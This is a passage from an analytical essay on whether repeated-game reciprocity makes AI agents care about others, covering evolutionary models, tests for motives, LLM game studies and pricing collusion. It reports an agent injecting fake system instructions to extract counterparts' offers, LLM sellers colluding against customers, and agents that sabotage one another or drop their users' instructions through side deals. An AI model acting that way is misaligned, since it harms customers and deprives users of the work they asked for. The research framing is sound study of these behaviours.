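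This morality may lead someone to cooperate reliably without putting any weight on their partner's welfare, so it isn't quite the same as caring about the partner. Because the test depends only on the individual's own payoff, it is also a poor guide to helping someone with different tastes.

Individuals can also seek out similar partners. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, assume that people keep changing partners until no two of them would both do better by pairing up. Selfish types can lose out because they may settle into inefficient play. Types that maximise the joint payoff avoid this, but they may accept a very unequal share of it. Every fixed weighting of own payoff against joint payoff also loses in some game.

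Two other kinds of preference do well if types are visible. Individuals with one kind put efficient play first and their own payoff second, so they will leave a partner that takes too much. Those with the other kind are parochial. They get satisfaction only from dealing with their own type, with whom they maximise the joint payoff. If types are hidden, only parochial preferences keep their advantage. Other individuals may hesitate to leave a bad partner because the next one could be a different type, but parochial individuals get nothing from outsiders, so they lose nothing by leaving them.

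The care that evolves in this model is therefore real but narrow, and long relationships may also narrow it. Wang and Wu cite a model by Avataneo in which selection favours universalism when partners are unlikely to meet again and particularism when they are likely to. A designer who keeps agents in fixed pairs to encourage reciprocity may thus also favour care that extends only to the partner.

### Learning rules that count the partner's payoff

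In a repeated game, partners can respond to what an agent does without knowing what it wants. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of learning in this setting. In both, a player makes small random changes to a memory-one strategy and keeps those that better serve its objective. A selfish learner's objective is its own payoff. Under fairness-mediated team learning, a player usually tries to increase the pair's joint payoff when the two earn about the same, and to reduce the gap when they don't.

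In a simulation, 100,000 pairs of players with random starting strategies played a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. When both players were selfish learners, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and the great majority in mutual defection. When one player was fairness-minded, most pairs ended up cooperating. These pairs also reliably escaped mutual defection when both players began by always defecting, which two selfish learners never did.

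At mutual defection, both players earn 0, so the fairness-minded learner tries to raise the joint payoff and starts to cooperate occasionally. This lowers its own payoff at first. If its selfish partner takes advantage, the gap between their payoffs grows and the learner works to close it, which makes its cooperation conditional. Once the learner's strategy makes cooperation the partner's best response, the partner learns to cooperate out of self-interest.

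Both parts of the objective, joint payoff and fairness, are necessary. Players that cared only about the joint payoff tended to cooperate unconditionally, and selfish partners exploited them. Players that cared only about fairness got equal but low payoffs. Players that cared about fairness and their own payoff did little better than selfish players.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with each rule spreading according to its users' payoffs. The outcome depended on how long players had to learn before selection acted on their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning won, because the fairness-minded learners had lost payoff in their early attempts to cooperate and had not yet benefited. With more than about 60 steps, fairness-minded learning took over, even when it started with a tiny share of the population. Between these limits, the more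 common rule tended to win.

Selfish learning could survive in games where two selfish learners already reach the highest joint payoff, even if they divide it unfairly. One example is a game in which the players do best by choosing different actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, even an agent judged only by its own earnings can do better if its objective includes its partner's earnings.

This gives a self-interested developer a reason to build agents that care about others' payoffs. It doesn't show that such agents would arise by themselves, because the researchers wrote both objectives and selection was only between those two. Fairness-minded learners also need to know what their partners earn, and they pursue joint success and equality rather than whatever their partners want.

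McAvoy and colleagues also looked for signs of these motives in people by reanalysing the experiment in which participants unknowingly played extortionate or generous programs. Participants cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds with either kind of program. By the last three rounds, this had risen to 85% with the strongly generous program but only to 33% with the strongly extortionate one. Selfish learners would have come to cooperate more with both, so participants seem to have given up money to avoid an unfair split.

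### Generosity towards strangers

People also help strangers they will probably never see again. In evolutionary models by Delton and colleagues and by Bear and Rand, uncertainty about meeting again favours generosity even in encounters that turn out to be one-off.

In the running example, if the partner will reciprocate as long as the two go on meeting, the agent loses 17 at δ = 0.9 by mistaking a long relationship for a single encounter, but only 1 by making the opposite mistake. It should therefore cooperate whenever the chance of meeting again is above one in eighteen. The same threshold applies to the chance that a partner will reciprocate, when that is uncertain.

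This remains true when the evidence suggests that the encounter is a one-off. Suppose half of all encounters lead to long relationships, and the agent has a clue that correctly identifies each kind 90% of the time. Even when the clue points to a one-off encounter, the two still have a 10% chance of meeting again, so the agent does better to help.

Finding out for certain whether an encounter is one-off may not be worthwhile either. If half of all encounters are one-off, knowing which ones would raise the agent's payoff by an average of 0.5 per encounter. If checking lowers its payoff by more than that, the agent does best to help everyone without thinking about it.

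This is a possible route from calculated reciprocity to a general habit of kindness. In people, the habit might be a feeling, as Trivers proposed for friendship and sympathy. But a purely selfish agent with the same information would behave the same way, so the argument explains the generosity without showing that the agent cares. If a training environment clearly marks which encounters are one-off, even the habit loses its advantage.

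### Whether training does what evolution did

Evolution can produce care because it selects among creatures that want different things, whereas reinforcement learning usually trains an agent on one fixed reward. In Bester and Güth's game, two naive learners rewarded with their own payoffs move towards an effort of 8, the selfish outcome. Altruism was advantageous because of how the partner responded, and the learners' gradients leave out that response.

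A learner that allows for its partner's response would choose about 8.6 against a selfish partner and earn slightly more than 64. It would behave like a mild altruist, but only because it had predicted how its partner would react. Learning-aware training produces this foresight, which in this game can take the place of caring about the partner.

Training an agent against copies of itself doesn't reproduce the effect of assortment either. The copies are identical, but a naive algorithm still updates each one as if the other's behaviour were fixed. The evolutionary models are more relevant if a designer keeps and copies the most successful of many agents, since this selects whole agents, including their goals. They apply most directly if the agents' reward functions also vary and compete.

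The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a broader case against expecting care to emerge in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). He is responding to the suggestion that a mind that grows up among others, and does better by treating them well, might make kindness one of its core goals, as people did. He grants as evidence for this view that people can often detect partners who don't really care, and that evolution hasn't made everyone a sociopath, but he raises four objections.

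- *Kindness has substitutes.* It helped our ancestors to form alliances and trust one another, but a reputation for honesty can do this too, as can a mind whose reasoning others are able to inspect.
- *Human kindness depends on many details.* These include how far people adopt one another's goals, how long their patience lasts and what kinds of cheating they notice. A mind that settled these details differently might not be kind in any sense we would recognise.
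- *Empathy may depend on how human brains work.* People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone's pain hurts. An AI may have no such overlap.
- *Reflection may remove it.* An AI might notice that it is kind only to people it can see. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone, or by dropping it.

Much of the research on reciprocity supports the first objection. Tit-for-tat, chips and public records can sustain cooperation between agents that care only about their own payoffs. Frank's argument and the Bester and Güth model show that caring about others can add something to these mechanisms, but only when others can recognise it.

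The other objections are less certain. A commenter sympathetic to the view Soares criticised agreed that kindness won't appear by default, and that repeating the selection pressures of human evolution would be a bad plan. But the commenter thought the details of our ancestry matter only through the minds they produced, so designers might be able to copy the relevant machinery without repeating the history. The commenter also doubted that reflection would usually destroy kindness, because an agent that already values others, and approves of doing so, would try to avoid changes that removed this value. It would still be difficult to make the value secure enough for the agent to protect it. Another commenter said experiments could settle whether agents reliably develop kindness in suitable environments.

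Steven Byrnes, who studies how social instincts work in the brain, objects more directly to the idea that reciprocity leads to care. He accepts that game-theoretic equilibria help explain human cultures, and thinks they could be useful among AIs that already care about people. But he doesn't think they would make an AI start caring. In his view, an agent that learns by reinforcement needs a drive towards kindness in its reward function to care about others. The presence of other agents only changes what it learns about earning its reward. Brewers, for example, look after their yeast and both benefit, but the brewers don't need to feel anything for the yeast.

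Byrnes also pointed out that AlphaZero, the game-playing program, wouldn't learn kindness if it trained with other agents. A reader replied that AlphaZero plays games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The reader argued that in a game where both could gain, it would learn what other agents want and find ways to reach its own goals that also let them reach theirs. Byrnes answered that predicting an opponent doesn't mean accommodating it, unless the opponent can take revenge. The reader has a good case that such an agent would serve others' preferences when they can respond, but it would still do so as a means to its own goals, as the brewers do.

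The same reader also argued that the data an agent learns from matters as much as the algorithm, and would be surprised if real interactions among many agents produced only sociopaths who can't signal kindness. This is close to Frank's argument, and both require that kind agents be recognisable and that training favour the disposition itself over a good imitation.

Byrnes thinks that an evolutionary search over reward functions could in principle produce kindness, but he expects developers to avoid it because it is expensive and they can write reward functions themselves. They could include other agents' payoffs directly in those functions, as Baker did during training. An agent trained this way has a reason to help even when nobody can repay it. It still might not value the help for its own sake, because it could learn some other goal that earned the same reward in training.

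Language models don't fit either side of this argument neatly, because they first learn by imitating people, whose writing already contains much moral judgement. Another reader suggested to Byrnes that such models already apply moral intuitions to unfamiliar cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, which he attributed mostly to imitation. But he expects reinforcement learning to increasingly influence how AIs behave, and competition to favour systems that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules. If he is right, any care in language models that learn to reciprocate may come from human writing, and further training for reward could gradually weaken it even while they go on cooperating.

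## Testing what the agents have learned

If two trained agents cooperate in every round, their moves alone don't reveal why. At least four explanations fit.

- *Unconditional helping.* The agent makes its usual helpful move whatever its partner does.
- *Strategic reciprocity.* The agent helps only while it expects helping to bring it more than it gives up.
- *Habit.* The agent repeats a rule that earned reward in training, such as tit-for-tat, even where the rule no longer pays.
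- *Valuing the partner's preferences.* The agent gives weight to what the partner wants for its own sake.

These explanations predict different behaviour when the partner or the situation changes. A tester can therefore freeze the agent's policy, so that it stops learning, and observe how it behaves in situations that were rare in training.

### Seven tests

The simplest test pairs the agent with a partner that always cooperates. A strategic agent should exploit this partner once it knows the partner won't retaliate, which it can learn by defecting once. Suppose the agent thinks its partner either plays tit-for-tat or always cooperates. In the running example at δ = 0.9, a trial defection lowers the agent's payoff by 1.7 against tit-for-tat and raises it by 9.1 against constant cooperation, so the agent should try one unless it is more than 84% sure its partner plays tit-for-tat. An agent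 that never defects may care about its partner, or may never have learned to experiment. An agent that exploits its partner isn't necessarily calculating either, because win-stay, lose-shift starts doing so after a single accidental defection.

Pairing an agent with a partner that always defects tests whether the agent's help depends on what it gets back. An agent that keeps helping isn't reciprocating, but one that stops may still care about its partner, just as people may refuse to let a friend they care about exploit them.

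Announcing that a round is the last removes the prospect of future rounds without changing the partner. The partner should have cooperated until then, because otherwise the agent may defect in retaliation. The tester should also run the same history without the announcement and compare the results. If the agent cooperates both times, it may not have understood the announcement. The tester can check this by seeing whether the agent still spends resources on something that would be useful only in the next round.

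Pairing an agent with a stranger who has no record is an informative test only if the two will never meet again and nobody else will learn what the agent did. Otherwise even a selfish agent has good reason to begin by cooperating.

If the partner can never repay, it has no move to make, and the agent only decides whether to give up 1 so that the partner gets 3. The tester can then vary the partner's gain, b. An agent that puts a weight of α on its partner's payoff gives if αb is greater than c, the amount it gives up. So if it gives when b is 3 but not when b is 1.5, α lies between 1/3 and 2/3. If it gives even when the partner gains nothing, it is probably following a habit.

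Testing whether an agent responds to unusual preferences requires an environment with at least two kinds of favour. If every partner in training wanted apples, the tester introduces one that wants pears and lets the agent find this out. An agent that keeps bringing apples after that has learned to repeat a particular action, not to fulfil its partner's preferences.

Finally, the tester can present the same game differently by renaming the actions, reordering them or telling a different story about the same payoffs. These changes do not alter what the partner wants or what the agent can earn.

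The table shows what each explanation predicts, taking tit-for-tat as the habit.

| Test | Unconditional helping | Strategic reciprocity | Habit | Valuing the partner's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner always cooperates** | Helps | Exploits, if it finds out | Helps | Helps |
| **Partner always defects** | Helps | Stops | Stops | Could do either |
| **Announced last round** | Helps | Defects | Helps | Helps |
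| **Stranger, met once in private** | Helps | Defects | Helps | Helps |
| **Partner can never repay** | Helps | Doesn't help | Helps at first | Helps |
| **Partner has unusual wants** | Does the usual favour | Adapts, if the partner can repay | Does the usual favour | Adapts |
| **Same game in other words** | No change | No change | May change | No change |

Some encouraging results have several possible explanations. An agent that cooperates with cooperators and stops cooperating with defectors may be acting strategically, following a habit, or caring about its partners but refusing to be exploited. A high average rate of cooperation is even less informative, because it depends on which partners the tester chose.

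The best evidence that an agent values a partner's preferences comes from combining tests. The agent would have to satisfy the unusual wants of a partner that can never repay it, and do so in private and regardless of how the tester words the situation. Even then, it might be following a learned routine of finding out what others want and providing it, or it might suspect that the tester is watching and rewards good conduct.

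### Language models in repeated games

Language models can take most of these tests without further training, because a tester can describe the game in the prompt. An early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023; later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*), tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against each other and against simple fixed strategies. GPT-4 did well in the prisoner's dilemma but was unforgiving, always defecting after its partner had defected even once.

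GPT-4 did worse in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each has a different favourite. Players can take turns so each gets its favourite half the time, but GPT-4 failed to match this simple pattern. The failure matters for preference fulfilment because taking turns means going along with a taste one doesn't share, which the donation game can't test.

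Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end after each round to test whether language models take future rounds into account. They ran seven tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and collected almost 32,000 decisions with the models' stated reasons. The prompts included the chance that the match would end and an instruction to maximise total score. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

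| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| **25%** | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| **75%** | 2.2% | 95.7% |

The payoffs were those of the euro game, where steady cooperation needs a δ of at least 1/2. A 75% chance of ending makes δ 0.25, so Gemini switched to defection, as strategic reciprocity predicts. GPT-4o mini cooperated most where it had the least reason to, which fits unconditional helping or habit better than strategic reciprocity. Successful players multiplied between phases of each tournament. In the 75% condition, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. Each condition ran only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap in the last row is too large to be due to chance.

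*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the models knew the number of rounds and saw arbitrary letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows how three models responded to their partner's last move and to the final round.

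| Model | Cooperates after partner cooperates | Cooperates after partner defects | Cooperates in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 92.8% | 4.5% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in every round up to the ninth, then stopped completely. In their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models also went from frequently mentioning trust and reputation to using words like "strategic" and "defect". This is strategic reciprocity, much as Kreps and colleagues described for rational players.

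Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a "terminal value" for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, because people cooperate only about 10–20% of the time in a known last round. He adds that the model may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end. Based on the other columns, the model could also be reciprocating out of habit, regardless of whether the game is about to end. If 59% of its partners cooperated in round nine and it responded to them at its usual rates, it would cooperate in 57% of last rounds. Its low rate of cooperation after a defection is also evidence against a strong, unconditional concern for the partner's payoff. A better test would report last-round moves separately for partners that had cooperated throughout.

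Affonso also compares Gemini 3 models to grim trigger because they almost never cooperated after a defection, but tit-for-tat never does so either. To tell the two strategies apart, a tester has to check whether the model cooperates again once its partner has gone back to cooperating, as Akata and colleagues did with GPT-4. Affonso's results for the larger models are also imprecise, since each model played only one trial per combination of game and opponent.

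A tester can also have models write a complete strategy before the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) did this with four models from three developers, turned the strategies into Python programs, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. A tester can read each program and run it against any partner as often as necessary. The model might still play differently if it chose its moves one at a time.

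### When the wording changes the play

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines a model as strategically robust if it chooses each action just as often when a game's wording changes but its payoffs don't. Many models don't meet this definition.

Two prompts in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) differ only slightly. Both describe ten rounds with the same payoffs and tell the model to maximise its points, but one calls the actions "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), moralised wording increased cooperation compared with plain wording or wording about risk. The format of the persona (a description of the character the model should play) had an even larger effect. When both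 players had descriptive personas, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often than with plain ones.

Stating the payoffs can also change how models play. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) added explicit payoffs to realistic stories based on the prisoner's dilemma and a related game, Chicken. Averaged over 14 models, choices that fit a selfish equilibrium became 7.7 percentage points more common, and choices that maximised the joint payoff became 10.6 points less common. Some models changed by 15 to 30 points, while others, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, hardly changed. In 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs and no story, most models defected.

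Rewording a game doesn't always change how models play it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) redescribed a public goods game as a community project, and Llama 3.3 70B still contributed generously while o1-mini still tended to keep its tokens.

But the same Llama model behaved very differently in other experiments. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), it cooperated in 100% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it answered without reasoning first, whether it saw no past rounds or eighty. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after a partner cooperated and 22.2% after a partner defected. GPT-4o mini cooperated in about 90% of Payne and Alloui-Cros's rounds, half of Affonso's, and about a third of those in the gossip experiments when gossip was unavailable. These studies differ in their partners, payoffs, endings and wording, so their results don't contradict one another, but they make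 it risky to describe a model as cooperative or selfish on the basis of one prompt.

### Warm negotiators

Negotiation is closer to the work people give language-model agents than the prisoner's dilemma is. In a competition modelled partly on Axelrod's tournaments, participants wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another as buyers and sellers or over contracts with several issues. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that the competition involved more than 180,000 negotiations and that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues published the results in *PNAS*.

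Agents with warm prompts did better than agents with cold and ruthless ones. In an earlier version of the paper, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), another language model rated each prompt's warmth from 0 to 100. Warm agents expressed more gratitude and used more positive language. They did well because they reached more deals, not because they got better terms. Agents with dominant prompts earned more in the deals they made, but they and their counterparts created less value together.

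An agent called "The Art of the Deal" had instructions to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. Each encounter was separate, so agents could not retaliate later, but they could still refuse a deal. This gave each agent a selfish reason to offer something its counterpart wanted.

The competition is weak evidence about motives. "Therapist 2.0", one of the successful warm agents, was instructed to build rapport above all else, and then to use what it learned by listening to get as much value as possible from the deal. It paid close attention to what its counterpart wanted for its own purposes, as the grocer does. The agents were also warm because people had instructed them to be, so the competition doesn't show that negotiating would make agents warm.

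An agent could also succeed while treating its counterparts badly. "Inject+Voss" sent messages that looked like system instructions and tricked other agents into revealing the offers they were prepared to make. It claimed more value than any other agent, though its counterparts rated the experience among the worst in the competition.

### What the models learned from people

Developers had already trained all these models on a great deal of human writing, including stories about fairness and betrayal, advice on negotiating, and probably many accounts of the prisoner's dilemma and Axelrod's tournaments. They then trained the models to be helpful. A model that plays tit-for-tat may therefore be copying a strategy that people recommend, and one that helps a stranger may be doing what its developer rewarded. In most of these experiments the models' weights didn't change during play, so the games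 could reveal a disposition to reciprocate but not create a lasting one.

Affonso's comparison of model generations supports this explanation. Among OpenAI's smallest models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The games were the same, so the models or their training must have changed. Affonso found that a model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

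Human writing could also explain selfish play. A model may defect in a known last round because it has learned from textbooks that rational players do so. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that their models must have reasoned, because no text could have contained the winning strategy for an unfamiliar mix of opponents with uncertain endings. This is a good argument against simple recall, but the general principle that a shorter future favours defection is widely known, so a model could have learned it from people and applied it here. Helpfulness training can also produce selfish moves, because a model that follows instructions should try to maximise its points if instructed to.

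Hiding the game's name and the usual labels makes recall harder, but it doesn't remove what the model has learned about fairness. A better control would be to train two copies of the same model in environments that differ only in whether the model gains from reciprocity. In the running example, one copy could train at δ = 0.9 and the other at δ = 0.2. If both cooperate equally after training, the gains from reciprocity aren't the reason. The tester should also test both copies before training, to see what each would have done anyway.

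### Training a model with moral rewards

Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, can show what a particular reward adds. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They called the moves "action1" and "action2" to discourage the model from recalling the game from its earlier training. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the other player got nothing. The model played with either a fixed tit-for-tat player or another model in training.

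They compared four rewards:

- The *game* reward was the model's own points.
- The *deontological* reward was a penalty of 3 for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated.
- The *utilitarian* reward was the two players' combined points.
- The *mixed* reward was the model's own points minus the deontological penalty.

Tennant and colleagues call the moral rewards "intrinsic", but the term describes how the designer specified the rewards, not whether the model valued anything for its own sake.

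When the model was rewarded with its own points, it learned to defect, even against tit-for-tat. Over a long game, this earns 1 point a round, while steady cooperation would earn 3. The model probably learned this because training rewarded each move only with that round's points, which leaves out the partner's response. With the deontological penalty, the model almost never defected against a cooperator, and it learned to cooperate generally, although nothing rewarded it for cooperating with defectors. The utilitarian reward produced mutual cooperation. Switching from the points reward to either of these halfway through training also undid much of the selfish strategy.

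Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four other two-player games, with the moves relabelled "action3" and "action4", against a partner that moved at random. The models trained with the deontological penalty still avoided defecting against cooperators. Those trained with the utilitarian reward cooperated nearly all the time in every game, including one where defecting would have produced the higher joint payoff. Training had rewarded the joint payoff, but these models had learned only to make the cooperative move, which had always increased the joint payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

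This resembles the test with unusual wants, and the models behaved as they would if they had learned a habit. They also did poorly when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", because training had attached meanings to the labels. The models tended to choose the labels in similar patterns in unrelated prompts with no payoffs. In the transfer test, the cooperative move again had the lower number, so some of the apparent transfer could come from a habit of choosing the lower-numbered label.

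### Training language models against each other

Tennant and colleagues wrote the moral rules into the reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether reciprocity can develop without such rules. They had language models play against each other, training each on its own payoffs. Two of the three games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its name removed and its moves labelled A and B, and Split No-Comm, in which two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each agent values these items at 1 or 10, and both know the other's values.

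The third, Trust-and-Split, is more relevant to preference fulfilment, because each agent has to find out what the other wants. Each gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each at 1. They exchange messages, and then each proposes how many coins to take. The pair earns the most if both tell the truth and the coins go to whoever values them more, which gives each agent an average of 50 points per round over many rounds.

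After ordinary reinforcement learning, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all played greedily in all three games, although they had started out more cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents honestly told each other their hands, so each knew exactly what its partner wanted, but each still tried to take all the coins. This supports Byrnes's expectation that training for reward can weaken the cooperative tendencies models get from people, though the evidence comes only from small games that reward greed.

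Piche and colleagues then adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and used it to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The agents sometimes faced earlier versions of themselves, as Baker's had. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and defected against opponents that always defected. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41.6 points with each other, compared with 27.5 for greedy agents. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo 3 7B, failed.

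When Piche and colleagues removed only the Advantage Alignment term in the same study, every run became greedy, although the model had read the same human-written texts and played the same games. The untrained model's cooperative tendencies therefore can't explain the result by themselves. In Trust-and-Split, the untrained model earned only about 27 points, so the extra cooperation there came from training. The model's background knowledge may still have made cooperation easier to learn.

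Piche and colleagues also tested whether agents give others a reason to treat them well. They trained new agents, each rewarded only with its own payoff, against frozen opponents. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to take more than its share. The new agent sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate.

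When a partner always cooperated, the Advantage Alignment agents treated it less well. In Split No-Comm they earned 134 points and the partner earned 102.7. The two failed runs may account for part of this gap, but Piche and colleagues conclude that the agents partly exploit unconditional cooperators in both splitting games. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained by the same method cooperated with such a partner, so testing only in that game would have missed the problem.

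## Protecting third parties and partners who cannot repay

Piche and colleagues' agents took more than their share from partners that never retaliated. We should expect this, because reciprocity protects only those who can respond. Agents that have learned it perfectly may still do each other favours that harm outsiders. They may also abandon a partner that can neither help them nor retaliate.

### Favours at an outsider's expense

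If every favour in the running example also lowers an outsider's payoff by 3, two agents that serve each other gain 2 each per round, while the outsider loses 6. The outsider's loss doesn't enter the condition δ ≥ c/b, so the agents have just as much reason to cooperate as before. Long relationships, good memories and forgiveness of mistakes make this arrangement more durable too.

A designer could give the outsider's payoff a weight of β in each agent's reward. If h is the harm that each favour does, mutual service is worth b − c − 2βh a round to each agent. An agent that stops giving earns b − βh once, because its partner's last favour still does harm, and nothing afterwards. Serving the partner therefore pays if

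δ ≥ (c + βh)/(b − βh).

With h = 3, the threshold rises from 1/3 to 0.48 at β = 0.1 and reaches 1 at β = 1/3, where no amount of patience makes the favours worthwhile. The threshold stays at 1/3 for harmless favours, so agents can still exchange them. But the extra term protects only outsiders whom the designer has identified and whose losses the designer has measured.

### How sellers keep prices high

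Researchers have mostly studied this problem as collusion between sellers, where the third parties are the customers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines collusion as "secretive cooperation that harms another party", although sellers can achieve much the same result without exchanging messages.

Suppose two sellers buy a product for 10 a unit, and each round two customers will each pay up to 14 for one unit. Both customers buy from the cheaper seller, or one buys from each if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge 14, each earns 4 a round. A seller that charges slightly less gets both customers and earns almost 8, so each has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to 10. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and they call a price above the single-round equilibrium supracompetitive.

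When the game repeats, the sellers can respond to a price cut with a price war. Suppose they charge 10 for T rounds after any cut and then return to 14. A seller that undercuts gains almost 4 now and loses 4 in every round of the war, so undercutting doesn't pay if

δ + δ² + … + δᵀ ≥ 1.

At δ = 0.9, a price war of two rounds is long enough to keep the price at 14, though one round falls just short. The sellers can therefore forgive each other quickly, and their customers still pay 8 more per round than they would under competition.

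In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that learning algorithms can discover such strategies without being told to collude. Their sellers used Q-learning and could not communicate, but they learned to charge prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again. A 2016 study cited in *Institutional AI* (2026) had already found repricing algorithms widespread on major platforms such as Amazon Marketplace.

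Most simple learning algorithms don't end up colluding, however. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note that the Q-learning result depends on how much the agents explore and how alike they are. They paired seven standard learning algorithms with one another and with copies of themselves, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, prices had reached the competitive range in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't involve an algorithm called UCB, but two UCB sellers kept their prices near the maximum.

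### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without millions of rounds of practice. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds. The agents saw recent prices and their own earlier notes. The researchers instructed them to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

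Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Agents warned against doing anything that undermined profitability often earned close to what a monopolist would. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which told agents that a lower price can increase sales.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war. The agent then set significantly higher prices than it had the first time. Fear of retaliation therefore seems to be part of the cause, as the theory of repeated games suggests. When Garra repeated the main experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference between the prompts reappeared, but the collusion was weaker. Prices exceeded the one-shot equilibrium in 76% of runs with the first prompt and 29% with the second.

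Two sellers can collude more easily than a larger group. If n sellers share the customers equally, each gets 1/n of the joint profit and could take nearly all of it for one round by undercutting. Under grim trigger, the lowest discount factor δ that sustains high prices is 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes markets of three to eight seller agents, each paying the same wholesale price and trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings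 board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers with identical costs would also end up matching prices in ordinary competition, so matching alone doesn't show that customers paid too much.

Knowing that others will suffer doesn't reliably stop language models from colluding. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, offered agents secret tools for colluding in a bluffing game and a game about managing shared resources. The agents used the tools whenever doing so gave them an advantage, even if the description called the tools unfair and harmful to others.

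The outsiders can also be the people the agents work for. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The agents often sabotaged one another. In several runs with Claude Mythos 5, they instead held a performance contest, and the losers let the winner keep the code. The contest was much better than sabotage, and only one agent could have carried out its instructions anyway. But the losing agents gave up on their users' instructions because of a deal the agents had made among themselves.

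### What reduces collusion, and at what cost

The easiest measure is to tell agents not to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to this effect lowered prices almost to cost, below even the one-shot equilibrium. Garra's warning reduced supracompetitive pricing but didn't eliminate it, so a designer can't assume that an instruction will work equally well with every model and wording. When an instruction pushes prices below the one-shot equilibrium, sellers earn less than they would from ordinary competition, which gives a company a reason to leave it out.

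Changing the incentives worked better in Garra's experiments. One version reduced the agents' payoffs by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, and prices fell close to the one-shot equilibrium. Garra took the idea from a model by Harrington, in which damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine has no effect on it. Calculating such damages requires a good estimate of the competitive price, which is easy to obtain in a simulation but much harder in a real market.

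Adding another active seller had an even stronger effect, lowering prices below the equilibrium for a market that included the newcomer. To use this remedy, the designer has to run an extra agent that isn't part of the collusion and keep it from joining later.

Differences between the agents can also make collusion harder. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairs of equally patient agents kept prices high, and introducing differences generally weakened the collusion. A difference in model size alone didn't weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

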